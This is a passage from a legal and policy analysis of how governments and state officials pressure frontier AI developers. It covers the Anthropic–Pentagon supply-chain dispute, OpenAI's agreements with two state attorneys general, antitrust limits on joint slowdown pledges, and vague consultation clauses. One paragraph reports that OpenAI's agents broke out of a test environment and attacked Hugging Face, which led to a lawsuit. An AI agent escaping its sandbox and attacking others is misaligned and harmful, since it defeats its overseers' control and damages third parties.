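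The D.C. Circuit's majority was more worried about what Anthropic might build into Claude beforehand. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design the model to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

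Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in the case, had made an argument similar to the majority's after the August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason for barring a defence contractor from using Claude in its accounts department.

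The ruling in Washington is not final. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted two days later that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

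### Why companies comply

The Pentagon dispute was about the terms on which the government itself would use a model, so it is only indirect evidence about requests to withhold a model from someone else. But it helps explain why a developer would take such a request seriously. Much of what Hegseth demanded in his post had no legal basis, yet customers responded at once. Anthropic got a temporary injunction in four weeks and a judgment in six months, which is a long time for a customer deciding which AI supplier to build its products around.

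The rulings also have conflicting implications for how a developer can refuse, and a cautious lawyer would have to plan for both. If Lin is right about the Pentagon's motive, Anthropic got into trouble mainly for arguing in public, and a private refusal might be safe. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the refusal itself was enough to cause the trouble, at least where a developer builds restrictions into a model the Pentagon wants to use.

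Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute after dealing with the June export order and while its case in Washington was still undecided. Both gave the company obvious reasons to avoid another dispute, but it has not said whether they influenced its decision.

Compliance doesn't prove that officials coerced anyone. Developers had restricted their strongest cyber models before the White House asked them to, and they may share officials' fear of misuse. Some requests are also easy to grant. Waiting a few weeks for American tests hurts a developer far less than losing a product for 18 days, so it may agree even if it thinks a threat is unlikely. Anthropic's decision mainly disadvantaged the British institute, which had no part in the discussion.

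### When pressure becomes coercion

The US Supreme Court set the main limit on this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

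The court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use the threat of government action to make a private company punish or suppress someone's speech. An offer of leniency can count as a threat, because it implies harsher treatment for a company that refuses.

Judges look at the whole exchange to decide whether an official's request was persuasion or coercion. They consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No factor is decisive alone. An official with no regulatory power can still make a threat if the company has reason to think a colleague will carry it out.

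Hegseth's attempt to make defence contractors abandon Anthropic resembles Vullo's alleged pressure on insurers, in that each official used other companies' dependence on government approval or business to isolate a critic. Lin cited *Vullo* for the narrower point that the government cannot escape the First Amendment by saying that its target is business relationships. She decided the case mainly under the rule against retaliation, which protects a speaker the government punishes directly.

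The British request is much harder to challenge on this basis. The press reported no explicit threat, and the National Cyber Director, whose office made the request, does not issue export licences. Anthropic could point to Lutnick's order as proof that the administration had the means to hurt it. But it would also have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, and they could reply that they wanted time to fix vulnerable computers. No court has settled whether giving a model to a testing body is speech.

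A trusted-partner list could produce a clearer case. Suppose officials told a lab to drop a software company because the company's chief executive had criticised the president, and hinted at export trouble if the lab refused. That would closely resemble *Vullo*. If officials objected to the company's poor security instead, the First Amendment would probably not protect it. Without published criteria, a company removed from the list may never learn which reason applied.

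The company would also have to prove that the government caused its loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who blamed government pressure for social media companies' removal of their posts. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating content, and the plaintiffs could not adequately connect their injuries to what officials had said. A customer denied access to an AI model would face the same problem if the lab said it had made the decision itself for security reasons. Foreign organisations abroad have even less chance, because the Supreme Court has held that they have no First Amendment rights.

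Even a successful claim may not bring compensation. When *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the judges held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. That defence is harder to use for officials who make similar threats now, because the Supreme Court's ruling has made the law clearer.

### Secrecy, speed and published rules

Officials have good reasons to work informally. New models can find serious software flaws within days of release, while writing a regulation usually takes months. A detailed public test could reveal which capabilities worry the National Security Agency, and a developer may share more about a weakness in private than in a formal filing. Congress has passed no statute on who may receive a frontier model, so an official whose legal authority is doubtful may only be able to make a request. A request is also easy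 to correct, as the reversal over Britain suggests.

Those advantages depend on officials using their discretion well, and outsiders can rarely check whether they do. When neither the criteria nor the reasons are public, a company can't tell whether officials treated it like its competitors. It also doesn't know when to expect an answer. The lack of a statute is a weak justification for informal requests in the longer run, because officials can avoid asking Congress for authority as long as companies keep agreeing.

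The government can publish its procedures without revealing what it knows about threats. CFIUS handles classified evidence, yet companies know the deadlines for its reviews and the kinds of risk it considers. The White House could likewise keep its cyber benchmarks secret while publishing who can apply for trusted-partner status, which official decides and how long the decision may take. It could also give a rejected company an unclassified reason. These steps would not delay an urgent warning about a newly discovered flaw, and officials could still ask a developer to wait while they investigated.

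Published rules would not remove the pressure on developers to comply with requests that go beyond them, but a developer could cite the rules when an official asks to exceed a 30-day limit.

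## OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware

OpenAI's signed agreement with California's attorney general lists which of the company's decisions he must be told about and how far in advance, whereas the White House has published no rules for its list of trusted partners. OpenAI accepted the agreement in October 2025, along with similar terms from Delaware, so that the two states would not oppose its plan to restructure.

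### Why two state officials had leverage

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, which for OpenAI is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Members of the public can't easily enforce that purpose, so state law gives the job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere.

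OpenAI, a nonprofit, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, capped its investors' returns and kept the nonprofit in charge. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and would have run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Under charity law, the attorneys general had to ask whether the nonprofit would get a fair price for what it gave up, and whether it could still carry out its purpose.

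Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, could each have asked a court to stop OpenAI's restructuring, although OpenAI did not need a licence from either state. Even an unsuccessful suit might have lasted long enough to deter investors. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, OpenAI had told Bonta that many potential investors had already declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance.

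Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control (Frazier, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, 2025). Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. In September the two attorneys general warned that the restructuring could be in jeopardy if OpenAI did not make its products safe, especially for children and young adults (Miller, 2025).

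California signed its agreement on 27 October, and Jennings announced Delaware's the next day. Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, but neither formally approved it. Bonta agreed on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material.

### What OpenAI promised

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is more binding than its name suggests. It names a court for disputes, and its signatories confirmed that they had authority to bind the parties, Attorney General Bonta and the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The nonprofit controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint its directors. These shares work somewhat like a golden share, except that a charity holds them.

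| Paragraph | What OpenAI promised | Type of promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep both headquarters in California, subject to the boards' legal duties | Substantive duty |
| 2 | Leave the nonprofit with the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and a power to remove them, while it holds the Class N shares | Substantive duty |
| 3, 4 | Give the company the nonprofit's mission; publish the OpenAI Charter, which sets out its principles | Substantive duty |
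| 5, 6 | Have the nonprofit's directors act with loyalty and care for the mission and carry out its charitable purpose | Substantive duty |
| 7 | Get the nonprofit's written approval for six types of company decision, including a sale of material assets | Consent, held by the nonprofit |
| 8 | Have the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Substantive duty |
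| 9 | Give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security; send Bonta the contract that creates it, and any material amendments | Consent, held by the committee; notice to Bonta "promptly" |
| 10 | Keep the committee's chair off the company's board, but let him attend its meetings and see its information | Substantive duty |
| 11 | Preserve the committee's power to halt releases; tell Bonta before any material change to its authority | Veto, held by the committee; advance notice to Bonta, with no set period |
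| 12 | Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Substantive duty |
| 13 | Give the nonprofit the research, models and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge | Substantive duty |
| 14 | Within a year, have one more director who serves only on the nonprofit's board | Substantive duty |
| 15, 16 | Have a majority of independent directors on the company's board, and adopt governance and conflict-of-interest rules | Substantive duty |
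| 17 | Report publicly on progress towards the mission at least once a year | Substantive duty |
| 18 | Make senior company figures available to Bonta's office quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year | Close to consultation |
| 19 | Tell Bonta before the nonprofit consents to four kinds of change | Notice, at least 21 days |
| 20 | Give him all material facts about such a change and pay for his review | Duty supporting the notice right |
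| 21 | Train directors who sit on both boards every year | Substantive duty |

The memorandum gives Bonta notice rights, regular meetings and duties he can ask a court to enforce, but no veto. It does not oblige OpenAI to consider his comments at the meetings, so he does not quite have a consultation right either.

Delaware's statement of no objection closely follows these terms. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, matches most of Delaware's paragraphs to California's, including the 21-day notice. Jennings described her right to notice more loosely, as covering "significant changes in corporate governance". Her announcement doesn't mention the headquarters promise, which mattered mainly to California.

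### How the 21-day notice works

The memorandum calls the nonprofit the "NFP" and the company the "PBC". The NFP must give Bonta "at least 21 days’ prior written notice" before consenting to:

- "a change of control of the PBC";
- "any change to the PBC mission as set out in the PBC Delaware charter";
- an amendment to that charter that would remove the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or that "otherwise reduces in any material respect the rights of the Class N shares";
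- "the relocation of the headquarters of the NFP or PBC outside of California".

The 21 days start when Bonta's office receives a complete notice from the nonprofit, and a notice that lacks required information counts as unfiled. Bonta can ask for more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Once the 21 days have passed, however, the nonprofit can consent even if he opposes the plan. The memorandum mentions the cost of "making the determination" but doesn't give him the power to approve or refuse, so he would have to persuade a court to intervene.

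The agreement has no end date and "can only be terminated upon written consent of both Parties". Some of the nonprofit's powers could end sooner, because they last only while it holds the Class N shares, which its own board can decide to give up. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control, but the notice clause does not expressly mention giving them up.

Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines and does not void a transaction if the nonprofit fails to give notice. Bonta reserved all his other legal rights, so he could still sue under charity law or any other applicable law.

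### Testing the triggers

If OpenAI agreed to merge with another developer, the nonprofit would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice if the deal would give that developer's shareholders control of OpenAI Group, change the company's mission, or materially weaken the Class N shares. But if OpenAI bought a smaller rival and the nonprofit's rights stayed the same, no one would have to notify him. The company can also pay for an acquisition with new Class B shares without triggering the nonprofit's right to approve new voting stock.

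OpenAI would not have to notify Bonta of a foreign compute contract, whatever its value. On the day of the restructuring, OpenAI announced that it had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (Fortune, 2025). A contract of that size with a Gulf supplier would not meet any of the four triggers. Bonta might hear about it at a quarterly meeting, but OpenAI has no duty to wait for that meeting before signing.

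The safety committee has an approval right over safety and security, which could apply if the contract meant storing model weights in a risky location. The nonprofit would have to approve a contract that also sold a material part of the company's assets. Neither approval would trigger the 21-day notice, so the company might need the nonprofit's consent for a foreign deal that the attorney general did not know about.

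OpenAI would have to give advance notice of any material **change in the safety committee's powers**. The memorandum sets no minimum period, so a letter sent the day before might be enough. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a change is material. Taking away the committee's power to halt a release would clearly count. Cutting its staff probably wouldn't, even if the committee could no longer examine a model properly, because its formal authority would stay the same. Outsiders would struggle to check whether that authority had changed, because the memorandum defines it partly by reference to a September 2024 board document that, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published.

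These agreements therefore give the two states much more influence over who controls OpenAI than over what it sells, buys or promises to outsiders.

### What has happened since

OpenAI confidentially filed for a public share offering in June 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. An offering does not trigger the notice clause if the nonprofit keeps its Class N shares and all their rights. If new investors insisted on electing some directors, OpenAI would have to give notice and then amend the company's charter. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has sent either state a notice related to the offering.

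Other states, which have no rights under the October agreements, have put pressure on OpenAI by different means. In *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, Stan (2026) reported an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection. A coalition of Republican-led states asked the SEC to look closely at OpenAI's public offering because their pension funds might own the shares. They cited the personal financial interests of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in companies that did business with OpenAI (Montana Attorney General, *Attorney General Knudsen asks SEC to strictly scrutinize OpenAI’s filings*).

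In April 2026, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing over the restructuring, and argued that his case could undermine the agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. Bonta's office said only that it was reviewing OpenAI's letter.

The clearest public sign of compliance came on 9 September, seven weeks before the one-year deadline, when the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board but not the company's. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, that might exclude Christiano, who was not on the board in October 2025. Delaware's announcement does not contain that restriction, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, accepts that his appointment met the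 requirement.

Bonta took his strongest action against OpenAI without relying on the notice clause. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the nonprofit and the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Bonta is seeking injunctions, repayment of improper gains and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation proved at trial.

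Neither is a charity-law claim, although the safety committee's responsibilities cover model development as well as release. One likely reason is that the state can seek penalties under the unfair competition law without proving that the nonprofit's directors broke their duties. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

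### Too weak or too far-reaching

Most critics think the agreements are too weak, mainly because the same people sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also serve the company, so they are on both sides when the company asks the nonprofit for consent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

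Not For Private Gain adds that other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit is also due extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed.

OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, maintained that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". Todor Markov, a former employee, gave a better reply, telling Obsolete that the overlap matters less because the nonprofit's directors still owe a legal duty to its mission. An attorney general can sue them if they let the company ignore it. Not For Private Gain also calls the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal, which would have ended nearly all of the attorneys general's oversight of the business. But that oversight still depends on the information they have. They can't easily prove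 that a director voted for the wrong reasons, and the 21-day notice covers few of the decisions where profit and safety are likely to conflict.

The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* says it does. That omission is a weakness in the deal, because part-time directors can hardly check a company with thousands of employees on their own.

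The opposite objection is that two state officials should not have this much influence over a technology that affects the whole country. Before the deal, Frazier argued that states often lack the resources to oversee such companies, and that relying on states leaves labs and investors unsure how each one will enforce the law. He favors a federal charter for frontier developers.

But OpenAI chose to become a charity and accepted the tax benefits and public duties that came with it. Frazier himself compares its founding mission to a contract with the two states. Part of his objection is also weakened by the agreements' narrow triggers, which let OpenAI make most commercial deals without telling either attorney general. On resources, the nonprofit has to pay for outside experts when Bonta reviews a change he has been notified of. Frazier's concern about uneven oversight is harder to answer,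 because a rival that was never a charity, such as Anthropic, can change its ownership without having to give either state a comparable explanation.

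## Pledges between rival developers and the need for competition clearance

OpenAI could promise a rival that it would delay its next model. Its agreements with California and Delaware wouldn't require it to give those states 21 days' notice of such a promise. Federal competition law is a bigger obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat a joint promise to slow down as an agreement among competitors to offer customers less.

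Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this problem in September 2026 when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that each lab give outside evaluators permanent access, that labs in democratic countries coordinate with one another, and that governments later seek agreement with authoritarian states.

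The competition problem comes from the coordination step, in which labs would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer could continue training or release it. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

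The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, though not all on the same terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and said they needed no waiver to talk. He may well be right about talks, but an agreement to train smaller models could still need a waiver.

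### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement between rivals, including price-fixing and output restrictions, are illegal "per se", without any such weighing. If every cement maker in a region agreed to close one kiln, prosecutors would not have to prove that prices rose. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause takes the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

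A safety motive may not protect a pledge between rival developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mainly on people outside any transaction. But unsafe engineering also harms outsiders, such as people who cross a badly designed bridge, so the scale of the harm is the labs' better argument.

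The risk also depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the other labs, which then stop developing similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead finds little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and the most if they all sign a formal agreement. As a compromise, each lab could contract separately with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another's product. Labs need firm commitments, verification and penalties to enforce a pause, but a plaintiff could use the same terms to prove they had an agreement.

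### What a developer can promise alone

A lab that decides on its own to slow down needs no clearance, because section 1 applies only to agreements. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei again listed steps Anthropic had taken alone, alongside his principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

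A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the labs might be better off slowing together, but each has a reason to carry on. This makes conditional promises attractive. Anthropic had already said by June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

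Conditional promises are legally riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over "invitations to collude" that nobody accepted. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with using a call with investors to tell its main rival how they could end a price war. The promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter is also unilateral as written, but OpenAI could hardly assist a rival without some agreement between them.

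Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed that month to slow down (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so alone. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

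If courts accept that argument, labs will have a reason not to ask for permission. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by rivals is not enough. The executives publicly endorsed pacing, but they named no shared date or limit. Lehane's disclosure may be more useful to the plaintiffs, though he described joint work on safety rather than a slower pace.

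The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior lab employees asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. That statement is weak evidence, because competition law generally lets rivals lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, but agreeing among themselves to slow down would risk violating competition law.

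### Four routes to protection

| Route | Who starts it | What officials must find | What protection follows | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The companies write to the Justice Department before they act | No fixed test; officials decide whether they currently intend to sue | The department says it does not intend to sue; states and private plaintiffs still can | The department can change its mind at any time |
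| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing | Nothing | Courts apply the rule of reason; plaintiffs who win get actual damages, not triple | Officials cannot cancel the protection but can still sue |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The government invites companies to develop a voluntary agreement | The President finds a possible direct threat to national defence; the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive option would reasonably work | A defence against federal and state competition claims for actions within the agreement | It lapses after five years unless officials renew it, and they can end it sooner |
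| New legislation | Congress | Whatever the statute requires | Anything up to full immunity | Congress can repeal it, or let an agency suspend it |

A business review letter is the simplest to request. The department considers only proposed conduct, so a letter could not cover the weeks of talks that Lehane disclosed. The companies must describe their plan fully, and the department may decline to take a position. A favourable letter can also lose its value under new leadership. In 2015 the department told the IEEE, an engineering association, that it did not intend to challenge the group's new patent policy. Five years later, under a different antitrust chief, the department published a supplement criticising how people had used that letter.

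The research act gives officials the least discretion, but it is poorly suited to an agreement to pause training. Two labs could use it to limit their liability for a joint project on detecting deceptive models. But the act excludes most agreements that restrict the members' separate research, and a promise not to train a larger model is such a restriction.

Section 708 is the only existing route that could protect a real pause against private lawsuits, and the companies cannot invoke it themselves. Officials must supervise the meetings and keep records. The government used the provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. "National defence" includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an administration could plausibly use the provision for AI models that might enable cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Using it for a general slowdown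 meant to give society time to adapt would be much harder to justify.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law, but the exemption would have to cover state law as well, or state attorneys general could still sue. Congress could instead order the pause itself. Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at specified capability thresholds the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals, but also the least likely in the near term.

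### How discretion becomes a veto

No statute gives the Justice Department a veto over safety pledges. But suppose three labs draft a mutual pause and their lawyers advise them not to sign without protection. The labs request a business review letter, and officials do not reply. The department has no general legal deadline for answering and does not have to give its reasons. A court is unlikely to order it to issue a letter, since the letter would only state how officials intend to use their discretion. If the labs follow their lawyers' advice, they will not sign the pledge, even though no official has formally refused it.

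This works only if the companies are unwilling to take the legal risk, and Altman has suggested OpenAI would accept some of it. The department also has more power to stop a pledge than to protect it from legal challenge. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that agency guidance determines only how the agencies enforce the law, although judges may find it persuasive. A class action like *Buist* could go ahead even if the department approved of the pause.

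Officials can also attach conditions to any assurance they give the labs, such as excluding a particular model or letting another company join. Some conditions would protect competition, while others might serve the administration's wider AI policy. Political appointees are likely to have a say in which conditions are set. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust work in September, said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leadership merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*.

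### What officials had decided by December 2026

As of December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to have received formal clearance for a pacing agreement, or to have had a formal request refused. A request could still be pending, because the department normally makes requests public only after answering them. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Woodward said on 17 September that no lab had contacted his office, but that any lab that wanted a meeting would get one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than the "narrow waiver" Amodei had described.

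Woodward was also considering whether to update a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. An update could help labs exchange details of a newly discovered jailbreak, but might not cover release dates or the pace of development. Labs may already have some freedom to cooperate against common threats. In April Omeed Assefi, the department's acting antitrust chief, declined to comment specifically on reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models. He said only that the department monitored the area, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

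Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One wanted "prompt (!)" answers from the agencies. Another doubted that today's agencies would handle the job well.

### Whether officials should supervise these pledges

The case for supervision is that companies have used safety as an excuse to avoid competing. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI labs face a similar temptation, because a joint pause could save them billions of dollars on computing and protect their lead over smaller firms. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply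 suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

An official who sits in on the talks could check whether the labs were discussing dangerous capabilities or prices. But the same official might oppose any slowdown. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and a president who believes that is unlikely to find that the risk directly threatens national defence, as section 708 requires. His administration does take AI-enabled cyberattacks seriously, and it brought six companies together for the White House accord. It could therefore approve joint security work but block a slowdown.

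Trump's first administration faced a similar accusation over cars. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. The Justice Department opened a competition inquiry within weeks. One of its lawyers later told Congress that it did so the day after Trump attacked the companies on Twitter. The department's antitrust chief defended the inquiry at the time, saying that a popular goal does not excuse collusion. The department closed the inquiry after about five months without bringing a case.

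## How vague scope produces disputes, and how clauses can be drafted

In several of these episodes, officials could make broad claims because nobody had defined the words they relied on. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded only that Anthropic would "work with" the government on releases, and companies that wanted to become trusted partners could not find out who qualified. Unlike competition law, which courts have interpreted for more than a century, a new consultation right has no judgments behind it, so much depends on how the two sides word it.

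Suppose a frontier developer signs a binding contract with the US government that contains one sentence on outside dealings:

> The company shall consult the government before any significant external commitment.

The government and the lab could both sign a vaguely scoped clause in good faith, each believing it had got what it wanted. Disputes over what the clause covers start when the lab has a specific outside deal or commitment to agree to.

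### Five cases and five disputed words

The lab plans to rent $900 million of computing power over five years from a data-centre operator in the Gulf. Its finance department doesn't consider the contract "significant", since OpenAI's agreement with Amazon Web Services was worth $38 billion. Officials care less about the price than about the model weights the lab will keep there, and would worry about a $20 million contract on the same terms. Both readings fit the ordinary meaning of "significant", and the clause includes no measure for choosing between them.

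The lab also wants to let Britain's AI Security Institute test a model before release. It asks the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no objection. A week later the Office of the National Cyber Director complains that the lab never consulted it. The dispute is about which agencies count as "the government". It could easily happen, since the cyber office reportedly made September's request about the British testers. A cautious lab would have to ask every agency that might later claim an interest, and wait until all of them had answered.

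Then a hospital in Lyon buys an ordinary subscription. The sale is trivial, but the lab has thousands of similar customers abroad who together bring in a large part of its revenue. If "any" refers to each sale separately, the lab never has to consult anyone about them. If it refers to the whole business of selling to French hospitals, the lab should have consulted before the first sale. An official who became suspicious of one buyer could also argue that this buyer made the sale significant, and the lab might learn this only afterwards.

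Suppose the lab's chief executive signs a voluntary safety pledge at an international summit, as companies did in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, included a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the companies could not keep its risks below set thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes it as an announcement on behalf of the British and South Korean governments. The lab's lawyers would say that the pledge is not a "commitment" because a court cannot enforce it. Officials would reply that the signatories themselves called it a commitment, and that a lab keeping its promise might withhold a model from American agencies too.

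Finally, the lab and a rival spend six weeks discussing a joint limit on training. The lab tells officials the day before it signs. This counts as notice "before" the commitment, but both boards have already approved the text and neither company wants to reopen it. Officials would have preferred to hear before the first call, but the lab would have had almost nothing to tell them then.

### What a duty to consult requires

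The word "consult" could cause an argument in all five cases. A lab might think one email is enough, while the official who receives it expects weeks of discussion. English judges have defined the word in more detail than most, in cases about public bodies that must consult the people their decisions affect.

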